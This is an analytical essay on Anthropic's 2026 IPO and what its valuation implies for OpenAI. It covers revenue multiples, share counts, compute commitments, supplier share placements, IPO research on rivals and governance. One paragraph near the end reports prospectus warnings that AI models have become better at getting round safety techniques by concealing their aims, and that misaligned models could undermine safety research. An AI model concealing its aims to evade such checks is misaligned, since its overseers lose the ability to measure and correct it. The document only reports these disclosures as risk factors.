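Investors also wanted to know about things that ratios don't measure, such as governance. Before the S-1 came out, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but thought the filing could move the score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, depending partly on whether the founders kept control. OpenAI will have to answer similar questions about a more complicated corporate structure.

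### Working out OpenAI's price from Anthropic's

Multiplying the third-quarter revenues by four gives a yearly rate of about $68 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Both are probably too low as forecasts, because both companies were growing fast, but the same simplification applies to each. The formula then gives a value for OpenAI at any price of Anthropic's shares:

| Anthropic's share price | Anthropic's fully diluted value | Revenue multiple | Implied value of OpenAI |
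|---|---|---|---|
| $83, the offer price | $1.5 trillion | 22 | $880 billion |
| $110, passed on 1 December | $2.0 trillion | 29 | $1.17 trillion |

The shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in a week. The formula's estimate of OpenAI's value therefore rose by roughly $300 billion, mostly because of news about Anthropic. A benchmark that moves this much is an unreliable basis for pricing another company, especially one that won't list for months.

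The $1.5 trillion figure also needs checking, because it implies more shares than Anthropic's prospectus does. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) and other reports describe it as fully diluted, meaning that it includes shares which staff and others have the right to receive. At $83 each, $1.5 trillion requires about 18.1 billion shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) added up the figures in the 10 November version of the prospectus and found 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the IPO, or 15.93 billion with options and staff shares.

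Anthropic then enlarged the offering, and the underwriters used their full option, which brought the total raised in the IPO to $93.5 billion. Anthropic itself sold 1,103 million shares (Anthropic, 2026), 302 million more than in the earlier count. The extra shares bring that count to about 16.2 billion, worth $1.35 trillion at the offer price. Anthropic also sold 313 million shares to seven technology companies in a private placement. If the earlier count left those out, the total rises to about 16.5 billion shares, worth $1.37 trillion.

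Either way, at least 1.5 billion of the shares behind the $1.5 trillion figure are unexplained. They could be shares that Anthropic has set aside for future awards, or other rights that the simple count misses. The gap matters for OpenAI:

- With 18.1 billion Anthropic shares, OpenAI is worth about $880 billion.
- With 16.2 billion, it is worth about $800 billion.
- With only the 13.4 billion shares actually outstanding, it is worth about $650 billion.

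Private valuations usually include options and staff shares, so Anthropic's fully diluted figure is fairer to compare with OpenAI's. But uncertainty over the share count alone is enough to put OpenAI's valuation above or below the price it got earlier in the year.

### OpenAI's private valuations and the down-round argument

OpenAI was earlier valued at $852 billion, in the round that raised $122 billion. The comparison with Anthropic at its offer price implies a slightly higher valuation for OpenAI.

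By autumn OpenAI wanted much more, at first hoping to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. AI shares then fell sharply, and OpenAI settled for up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had received the first $11 billion or so by 6 November. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC report that the sum had reached $15 billion.

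At $1.25 trillion, investors were paying about 31 times OpenAI's revenue, while Anthropic's IPO investors paid 22 times Anthropic's. Pejic argued that this left OpenAI in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower company valuation than the previous sale. Pejic saw no reason to choose OpenAI over Anthropic without a heavy discount, and thought an IPO would probably value OpenAI far below $1.25 trillion. OpenAI would then raise relatively little cash for an industry that needs enormous amounts, and would look like a company in decline.

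An IPO below $1.25 trillion would be a down round, because investors had already paid in at least $15 billion at that valuation, even if the last part of the round had yet to arrive. Pejic called the $1.25 trillion a target. If it had only been a target, an IPO at $1 trillion would still have been a step up from $852 billion.

Whether one is likely depends heavily on which day's Anthropic share price is used. At Anthropic's offer price, the formula puts OpenAI 30 per cent below $1.25 trillion. At $110 a share the gap is about 6 per cent, and at roughly $117 it disappears. Anthropic's shares reached $121.04 on 3 December, which implies about $1.29 trillion for OpenAI. Pejic's article came out the next morning, when the trap no longer followed from Anthropic's price alone. The argument then depended on its other premise, that OpenAI deserves a lower multiple than Anthropic.

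The damage to OpenAI's cash would also be smaller than Pejic suggested. To raise $60 billion, OpenAI would have to sell 4.8 per cent of itself at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 6.8 per cent at $880 billion. Existing shareholders would dislike giving up the extra 2 per cent, and those who had just bought at $1.25 trillion would have to explain a loss. But OpenAI would still get its $60 billion if enough investors wanted the shares at the lower price. The harm to its reputation is harder to estimate and could be more serious.

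### Why the companies might deserve different multiples

The formula assumes that a dollar of revenue is worth the same at both companies. What a dollar of revenue is really worth depends on the profit it will lead to, and a rough version of that calculation is:

revenue multiple = growth × margin × profit multiple ÷ discount

Growth is how many times larger revenue will be in some future year, and margin is the share of that revenue the company will keep as profit. The profit multiple is what investors will then pay for each dollar of yearly profit. The discount allows for the return investors want while they wait.

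Suppose that investors look three years ahead and want a return of 12 per cent a year, so they divide the company's future value by about 1.4. They expect a profit margin of 25 per cent and a profit multiple of 25. Anthropic's revenue multiple of 22 makes sense if its revenue grows about fivefold in those three years, while OpenAI's 31 requires sevenfold growth. If OpenAI's revenue instead grows fivefold and it keeps only 15 per cent as profit, its revenue multiple should be about 13, which values the company at $530 billion. These inputs are invented, but investors could reasonably disagree by that much about either company.

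Growth could favour either company. Over a year Anthropic grew far faster, but between the second and third quarters the two grew at almost the same rate, and OpenAI's trend was better. Anthropic's revenue had risen by 144 per cent between the first and second quarters, but rose by only 47 per cent between the second and third. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, and other executives had to reassure major investors about the slowdown before the listing, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. OpenAI's growth had picked up after a slow period because of new models, AI agents and aggressive price cuts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Growth from price cuts may be worth less, because the cuts can lower the eventual margin.

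Anthropic clearly does better on losses. Pejic wrote that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times as large as Anthropic's. The table's figures give a ratio of only 19, but OpenAI's figure excludes share-based pay, which 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) put at $2.6 billion. Adding it brings OpenAI's loss to $13.5 billion and the ratio to 24. The ratio still isn't very informative, because Anthropic was so close to breaking even that a small change in its result would change the ratio enormously. Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter, so no such ratio can be calculated for that period.

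Losses per dollar of revenue make a steadier comparison. Anthropic lost about 3 cents for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI about $1.35. Anthropic's loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. It also spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs considerably more than power under long contracts. OpenAI's loss excluding share-based pay fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue in one quarter, but it is still much further from breaking even, which is the best reason to give it a lower multiple.

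Adjusting for a difference in accounting would raise OpenAI's implied value. Both companies sell some of their models through cloud companies, but they record these sales differently, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic records revenue of $100 and treats the $20 as a cost. OpenAI, for some of its partner sales, records only the $80 it receives. Anthropic's revenue therefore looks larger, and its multiple smaller, than they would under OpenAI's method. If that method cut Anthropic's quarterly revenue from $17 billion to, say, $15 billion, the multiple at the offer price would be 25 and OpenAI would be worth $1 trillion.

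Investors also have to use the same kind of revenue for both companies. OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of September, but multiplying its revenue for the whole quarter by four gives $40 billion. Annualised figures like OpenAI's usually assume that revenue from a recent month or so will continue for a year. Applying Anthropic's multiple of 22 to $50 billion values OpenAI at $1.1 trillion, but that compares OpenAI's latest sales with Anthropic's average for the quarter. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, also reported that the $50 billion was $20 billion lower than the figure OpenAI had given investors a month before, and investors may want a discount when figures change that much.

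Part of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is cash. The company had about $131 billion in late October, by Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, and the IPO and private placement added nearly $118 billion before fees. Subtracting both leaves about $1.25 trillion for the business itself, or 18 times revenue. At that multiple, OpenAI's business would be worth about $740 billion, plus whatever cash it holds.

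### Who gains from setting the multiple

If OpenAI had listed first at 31 times its revenue, the same formula would have valued Anthropic at $2.1 trillion, slightly more than the $2 trillion people were discussing in October and far more than Anthropic got. A high price for the first company helps the second, particularly if the second has better accounts, so on price alone Anthropic might have done better to wait.

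OpenAI had more to gain from going first. Investors would have priced its shares before they could compare it with a listed Anthropic, which was growing faster over the year and losing much less money. This advantage would have been limited, because Anthropic's private valuation was public knowledge and newspapers were reporting its revenue.

Anthropic's listing also barely changed its own revenue multiple. In May, private investors valued it at $965 billion, or 21 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. The IPO price was 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue. Nearly all of the increase in value came from higher revenue, so anyone valuing OpenAI could have used almost the same multiple six months earlier.

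Investors also disagreed about whether the new price was right. In *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026), Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, called the valuation "too rich for our tastes". Others had expected a higher one, and 24/7 Wall St. thought OpenAI's private round would become the benchmark for listed AI companies. Less than a week later, investors bought more than $90 billion of Anthropic's shares at a much lower multiple. That sale was about six times what OpenAI had raised and involved far more investors, so Anthropic's multiple is the better guide to what the public market would pay.

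## What a listing gives a company to use against its rivals

A higher share price lets a company raise more money for each share it sells, but that hurts a rival only if the money buys something useful. Frontier AI companies mostly buy *compute*, the use of specialised chips in data centres. They use some of it to train new models and the rest to run existing models for customers. Better models and more capacity bring in revenue, which pays for more compute.

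Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and had revenue of $11.6 billion, or a little over two dollars for each dollar spent. That average is a poor guide to what the next dollar would earn, because training a model costs money long before customers can use it, and extra capacity earns nothing if nobody wants it.

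Customers seemed to want more capacity in 2026. In a survey published in November by the technology analyst Nick Patience, 62 per cent of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 per cent for ChatGPT and 32 per cent for Google's Gemini. Some of these customers had simply used up the allowance on their plan, so the survey overstates the shortage. But the gap between Claude and its rivals suggests that Anthropic could have sold more with more chips.

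According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors that it would use the IPO money for general corporate purposes, including compute and infrastructure. This wording lets the company spend the money on almost anything, but in practice its contracts leave it much less choice.

### What the two companies have promised to spend

By 10 November, Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

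Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, went through the largest contracts in the October prospectus:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft never delivered |
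| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

A week later, Anthropic raised the Google figure to about $121.3 billion, Rijo reported. It has also begun leasing equipment for data centres that partners will run for it, with rent totalling $125.2 billion over five years.

Some of the $900.9 billion may not be spent. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counted $213.8 billion that depends on other companies' financing, buildings or permits, or that one side can cancel.

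OpenAI's commitments are nominally larger but harder to check, because it has not published a prospectus. The $1.4 trillion it planned to spend by 2033 included contracts from autumn 2025 that total $588 billion: a reported $300 billion with Oracle over about five years, $250 billion with Microsoft, and $38 billion with Amazon over seven years. The rest included less firm plans, such as a letter of intent with Nvidia. Nobody outside the companies knows how much OpenAI would have to pay if it used less capacity than it ordered.

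Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and the private placement after fees. That would cover about 20 months of its commitments at the first-year rate, or about a quarter of what it has promised to spend by the end of 2030. Customers will have to pay for most of the rest. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*), so a year and a half of sales would bring in more than the IPO did.

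### Why cash in hand still matters

AI companies have to order compute years before they know how much of it they can sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that a company that orders too little loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may not have the revenue to pay for it. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, a level of growth it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

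A simplified version of this rule is:

largest safe commitment = cash + revenue in a bad scenario − other costs

Extra cash lets a cautious company order more compute, even if it expects never to spend that cash. Suppose that in the bad scenario Anthropic has revenue of $300 billion by the end of 2030 and other costs of $150 billion. With the $131 billion it held in October, it could safely commit to $281 billion of compute. Adding $117 billion from the listing raises that limit to $398 billion, over 40 per cent more. The revenue and cost figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for other figures too.

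Ordering early also costs less than renting at short notice. If long contracts had saved Anthropic just over 11 per cent of the $5 billion it spent on short-notice compute in the third quarter, it would have had no operating loss.

The same contracts could hurt Anthropic if sales fell. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on compute. A year later it spent 55 per cent, largely because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had already ordered. If revenue in the first half of 2026 had been a quarter lower and the bills the same, the figure would have been 73 per cent. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) stressed that Anthropic cannot easily leave its suppliers, although its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic itself warned investors about investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance"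 (quoted in Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*).

Compute growth also depends on things other than money. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a case study of Anthropic for the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Anthropic could still lose capacity from two of its smaller suppliers. Lambda missed a deadline for a lease, so Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with it, and up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing that Nscale has not yet found. Anthropic's cash might help Nscale a little, since lenders to a data-centre builder want to know that its main customer can pay, but it can't get a late building finished on time.

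### Later share sales, borrowing and acquisitions

A listed company can raise further money fairly quickly because it already publishes accounts and its shares have a market price. Google, listed since 2004, announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore both competing with a company that already had this advantage, whichever of them listed first.

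Borrowing should become easier too, because lenders can read the accounts and know that shareholders lose their money first. SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds in the month it listed. But risky companies still pay a lot to borrow after listing. CoreWeave, the listed data-centre company, had unsecured bonds yielding around 15 per cent in November, according to Patience. And Anthropic had arranged credit from its suppliers while it was still private, including up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Most of this credit came with conditions. Amazon's becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity. Cash from an IPO has no such conditions, which may be its main advantage over supplier credit.

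Listed companies can also pay for acquisitions with their own shares. The seller knows what the shares are worth and can usually sell them later. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, a $10 billion acquisition would take about 120 million new shares. At $121.04, the price the shares reached on 3 December, it would take about 83 million, so existing shareholders would give up almost a third less. If the price fell, the same acquisition would take more shares and existing shareholders would give up more.

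Private companies can also pay for acquisitions with shares if the seller trusts their valuation. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy io, the device company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, in an all-share deal worth about $6.5 billion. A listing probably helps most with sellers who need cash soon or doubt the private valuation, and less with founders who want to join the buyer and share in its growth.

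### How staff sell their shares

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which are hard to sell while the company is private. The usual solution is a *tender offer*, in which chosen investors buy shares from staff at one price during a set period. The company decides when to hold it, who may take part and how much they may sell.

In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. The buyers included SoftBank. OpenAI had allowed sales of more than $10 billion, so the overall limit did not restrict how much staff sold. Anthropic also had a way for staff to cash out before its IPO. In February 2026, the financial news site Caproasia noted reports that Anthropic was planning an employee share sale at a $350 billion valuation.

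Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion three months after those reports. Anyone who sold all their shares at the February price would have missed most of that rise. Staff at a listed company can also sell too early, but once any restrictions end they can sell a little at a time without having to guess when the next tender offer will come. They can also tell a bank exactly what their shares are worth when they apply for a mortgage.

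Shares that employees can readily sell give a listed company some advantage in recruiting, especially with people who have waited through several delayed IPOs elsewhere. The advantage over OpenAI is probably small. An engineer choosing between the two companies in late 2026 could reasonably expect to be able to sell shares in either within a few years, and might care more about how much they would rise.

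### The $26 billion private placement

Alongside its IPO, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of shares directly to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC at the $83 offer price. Each company committed separately, and none had to buy unless the IPO went ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

The seven suppliers received Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these carry the same financial rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, but no vote except where the law requires one. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Suppliers can therefore profit if Anthropic does well, and later sell to ordinary investors, without a say in how Anthropic is run.

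Suppliers have an unusual reason to invest in their customers, because some of the money comes back as orders. Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in a customer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products, and those cost $400 million to make. The chip maker gets its $1 billion back as revenue, so it has effectively paid $400 million for $1 billion of shares. But if the customer would have bought the chips anyway, the chip maker has made an ordinary investment.

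Broadcom was already providing a financial backstop for a $35 billion order of chips for Anthropic to increase demand for its own products, Campbell and Pau reported in The Information. They called this a bigger gamble for Broadcom than for Nvidia, which had used similar methods but had more money. The roughly $1 billion that Broadcom spent in the placement was small by comparison. Micron and TSMC are less directly tied to Anthropic, since they make memory and chips for the whole industry, but they too benefit when AI companies buy more hardware.

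Google's Gemini models compete with Claude, but Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Google's cloud, and Google also sells access to Claude through that cloud. Google owned about 13 per cent of Anthropic after the offering. If businesses choose Claude over Gemini, Google loses some sales of its own model but gains as Anthropic's supplier, reseller and shareholder. Microsoft, which also sells AI products, is in a similar position.

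Anthropic warned in its prospectus that such suppliers could put their own compute needs first, and could learn things about its business that would help them compete. Denying them votes doesn't remove either risk, because both come from the supply contracts. Zinner noted that these contracts give suppliers rights over financing and unpaid rent that their shares do not, though there is no sign that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

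The placement also brought in less new money than its size suggests. Google paid about $10 billion, which halved the $20 billion of further financing it had already agreed to provide on certain conditions. AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards an earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. So only $13.5 billion of the $26 billion was new. Anthropic might have received the other $12.5 billion later anyway, but the placement let it get that money early and without having to meet the conditions.

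Microsoft and Nvidia also own shares in OpenAI, and Dina relayed a Reuters report that TSMC would invest up to $1 billion across the two companies, so the buyers did not choose Anthropic over OpenAI. A supplier that sells to everyone has little reason to help one customer defeat another, because it would rather have two large customers bidding for its chips.

### What research has found about competitors

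In *The New Game in Town* (2010), Hsu, Reed and Rocholl found that the share prices of listed companies in the same industry fell when a company completed an IPO and rose when a company withdrew a planned one. After a completed IPO, the competitors' operating performance also got significantly worse.

They attributed this to three advantages of the newly listed company: easier access to money, endorsement by reputable banks, and its *knowledge capital*, such as its research results. Differences in these helped explain which competitors did worst and which survived.

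The withdrawn IPOs make this evidence more convincing. Competitors' shares rose after the withdrawals, even though companies often withdraw when markets are weak, which should pull those shares down. Competition for customers may explain the rise, but so may the supply of shares. Braun and Larrain found that new shares can push down the price of similar ones, and a withdrawal would remove that pressure. Share supply can't explain why competitors' businesses did worse, so the operating results are better evidence of commercial harm.

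*IPO Waves, Product Market Competition, and the Going Public Decision* (Chemmanur and He, 2011) models two competing companies that can each choose to list. In the model, listing is costly but lets a company raise money cheaply and take market share from a private rival. The paper shows that a company may list even if it has enough money for its plans, because it fears that its rival will list.

A much simpler game with invented numbers gives the idea. Two private companies each earn 10. Listing costs 2, and a company that lists alone takes 4 from its rival:

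| | B stays private | B lists |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays private** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| **A lists** | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

A earns 2 more by listing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore list and earn 8 each, though they would have earned 10 each if both had stayed private.

Chemmanur and He also tested predictions from their full model on real IPOs. As the model predicted, companies that listed during a wave of IPOs were less productive and, after listing, less profitable than those that listed at other times, but they held more cash. This fits the idea that some listed because of their competitors and not because they needed the money. The evidence is indirect, because weaker companies may also list during waves because investors are less choosy then.

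In *Why Does an IPO Affect Rival Firms?* (2020), Spiegel and Tookes questioned the usual explanation for the harm to rivals, which is that listing makes a company stronger. A company might choose to list just as competition in its industry is about to get tougher, and its rivals would then do worse even if the IPO had no effect on them. They used a model of companies competing for each other's customers to separate these explanations, and concluded that industry-wide changes mattered more than any strength the company gained by listing.

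Their finding should make people cautious about interpreting what happens to OpenAI after Anthropic's listing. OpenAI had been cutting its prices aggressively before Anthropic listed, so if its margins shrink in 2027, the cause could be a price war that would have happened anyway. Hsu, Reed and Rocholl measured the share prices of competitors that were already listed, so their result applies more directly to Google than to OpenAI.

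### OpenAI raised $122 billion without an IPO

In the simple game above, listing is worthwhile only because a company that stays private loses 4 when its rival lists. If a private company can raise money as easily as a listed one, it loses nothing, and its best choice is to stay private and avoid the cost of listing. OpenAI came close to that position in March 2026, when it raised $122 billion from private investors, slightly more than Anthropic expected to keep from its IPO and private placement eight months later. At the rate of OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss, $122 billion would last almost three years.

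Anthropic didn't urgently need an IPO either. It had raised $65 billion privately in May. Mowshowitz calculated that by October it had used up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised, and that its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. Its remaining cash was almost twice the compute and other commitments due over the next year. Anthropic looks rather like the company in Chemmanur and He's model that lists even though it already has enough money, but that doesn't prove it listed out of fear of OpenAI.

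The case that a company needs a listing gets stronger later in the year. *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round* (Rao, 2026) reported that OpenAI began its autumn private round after postponing its IPO. *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round* (Wheatley, 2026) described the money as meant to fund the company until it listed. Even the full $20 billion would cover less than two quarters of operating losses at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic raised nearly $118 billion in November.

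Comparing the two sums is somewhat unfair to private investors, because OpenAI never asked them for $118 billion and was losing far more money than Anthropic. AI shares had also just fallen, which hurts any company agreeing a price that week. Still, OpenAI had to lower its $30 billion target, so private money was harder to get than in March. A company that loses over $10 billion a quarter can't count on another $122 billion round whenever it needs one.

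How much Anthropic gains from raising cash first depends on whether it can secure computing capacity that OpenAI then can't buy. If suppliers can build enough for both, OpenAI can catch up once it raises more. If chips and data-centre sites stay scarce, Anthropic could use its lead to sign contracts that tie them up for years. But OpenAI signed its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon in 2025, and those suppliers accepted its promises without waiting for an IPO.

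## What the first company to list gives up

When Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, OpenAI's staff could read it, while Anthropic still had to rely on newspaper reports for OpenAI's accounts. Parekh counted 335 pages in the document, 94 of them about risks. The first company to list also has to explain its business to investors, and the next company can build on that explanation. Anthropic was founded on worries about AI safety, and some people feared that shareholders would make it less careful.

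### What rivals, customers and suppliers learned

Margins were probably the most useful information in the S-1 for a rival. Kahn reported that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers. That is a margin of 85 per cent, the figure in the headline of The Information's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Anthropic spent much more on compute for developing future models than on serving customers.

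OpenAI can use these figures to estimate how long Anthropic could survive a price war. If Anthropic had to halve its prices and customers used its models no more than before, it would still take in over three times what it costs to serve them, but its sales would no longer cover all its compute costs. Parekh predicted that OpenAI "will price against" Anthropic's published margins. OpenAI had already been cutting prices for months, but the S-1 gives it a better idea of how far it would have to go.

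Customers also learned how much Anthropic needs them. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. About 80 per cent came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to customers who promise a minimum spend over several years. A large customer who has read the S-1 knows how much Anthropic wants such promises and can ask for a bigger discount.

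Suppliers can now compare their terms with one another's. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, added up seven compute contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of them by value. The next supplier to negotiate with Anthropic will know that it has accepted such terms before. Rival suppliers can also see that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could reach $3.1 billion a month under a contract that can be ended with only 90 days' notice, which makes that business an obvious target for them. SEC rules let companies black out some details of the contracts they file, but the totals and the exit terms were disclosed.

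The Information noted that journalists had already reported many of these details, and Parekh traced others to leaked drafts and Anthropic's own investor day. The S-1 therefore revealed less new information about Anthropic than it would have about a company nobody had written about. But it still gave rivals figures that Anthropic is legally answerable for, which are much safer to plan around than leaks.

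Anthropic also had to describe its legal troubles. In February it had refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, because those would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Competitors can quote this warning to nervous customers.

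Anthropic also gave investors more unusual warnings about its own products, including that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and it warned that misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) "could undermine that work". Its models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

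Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company planning to list. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down by mentioning extinction only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Companies have a legal reason to disclose every danger they can think of, since investors find it harder to sue over something they were warned about. The length of the warnings is therefore poor evidence of how worried Anthropic is. But OpenAI's lawyers can use them as a model for their own, including how to mention human extinction in an offer of shares.

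### The cost of teaching investors

Besides persuading investors to look past its $80.7 billion net loss, Anthropic offered them measures of its own. It reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026, excluding share-based pay and some other non-cash costs. It also introduced the term *compute efficiency* for its revenue per dollar of compute. By Parekh's figures, this ratio rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to just over two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI can now calculate the same ratio in private and decide whether to publish it.

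Within two days of Anthropic's filing, analysts were using it to explain how OpenAI might look better. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, named faster-improving growth and a large consumer business as likely advantages. One investor thought the consumer business could bring higher margins. OpenAI had also signed up 100,000 advertisers for ChatGPT. It can put these points near the front of its own S-1.

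The first public version of Anthropic's filing left out third-quarter accounts, and Primack thought Wall Street might want them before trading began. Some people accused the company of hiding them. Mowshowitz considered this unfair, since the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and the figures were easy to work out anyway. OpenAI can avoid the same suspicion by choosing a better date to file.

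Benveniste, Busaba and Wilhelm (2002) built a model of this problem in *Information Externalities and the Role of Underwriters in Primary Equity Markets*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Companies in the same industry share some uncertainty. For AI companies, this might be how much customers will eventually pay for models compared with what the models cost to run.
2. Investors can reduce the uncertainty only through costly research. They won't do that research unless they expect to earn the cost back, so the company has to sell its shares for less than they are worth.
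3. Everyone can see how the first IPO goes, and can infer what the well-informed investors concluded.
4. The second company's investors have less left to learn, so it can offer a smaller discount. If the first IPO goes badly, it can also cancel its own.

Each company would therefore like the other to go first. Suppose listing is worth 5 to each of two companies, and the research costs the first one 6. The first company would lose 1 and the second would gain 5, so neither wants to start, even though they would gain 4 between them if both listed.

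In the model, an investment bank that handles both IPOs can solve this by splitting the cost, so that each company pays 3 and comes out 2 ahead. The bank's regular investors accept a smaller discount on the first IPO because they expect a larger discount than they need on the second. The second company is then tempted to switch banks and keep the whole 5, so the arrangement works best when there are few banks to choose from.

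Some of this fits OpenAI and Anthropic well. They face much of the same uncertainty, and the same few banks were competing for both offerings. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's, with 20 other banks, and Parekh had earlier named Goldman as a lead bank for OpenAI's.

The model fits Anthropic badly because the cost of researching the company was probably small relative to the offering. About 1,200 institutions applied for shares. If each had spent $1 million on research, the total would be $1.2 billion, or about 1.5 per cent of the $81.3 billion the public offering raised. Even a few million dollars of research would matter much more for a small company raising $100 million. Anthropic's shares rose about 17 per cent on the first day, so the actual discount was larger, at nearly $14 billion on the public offering. But even if all of that had paid for research, which is very unlikely,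 it would be less than 1 per cent of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation.

Investors also had less to learn than they do in the model. In June, Axios played down the importance of Anthropic's listing first because Wall Street already knew both companies very well. Axios also expected OpenAI's S-1 to be public by the time Anthropic set its price. It wasn't, so OpenAI could learn more from Anthropic's IPO than Axios had expected. Anthropic could itself learn from SpaceX's IPO, which had already shown how investors and index funds would handle an offering of this size.

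The model predicts that companies will wait for others to list first, but OpenAI's executives reportedly worried about being second. If that report was right, they thought the benefits of going first outweighed what they could learn from watching another company list, and that was reasonable given the sums above.

### Who controls Anthropic now

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its charter's purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of an ordinary company have much less freedom. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by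 refusing, even if they had considered him the wrong owner (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer, and they could either hold back or release a profitable model they thought dangerous. Delaware's courts will generally accept the way directors balance the shareholders' interests against the mission if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in the decision, and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. Directors may not ignore either the shareholders or the mission, but within those limits the law protects a decision that looks reckless almost as well as a cautious one.

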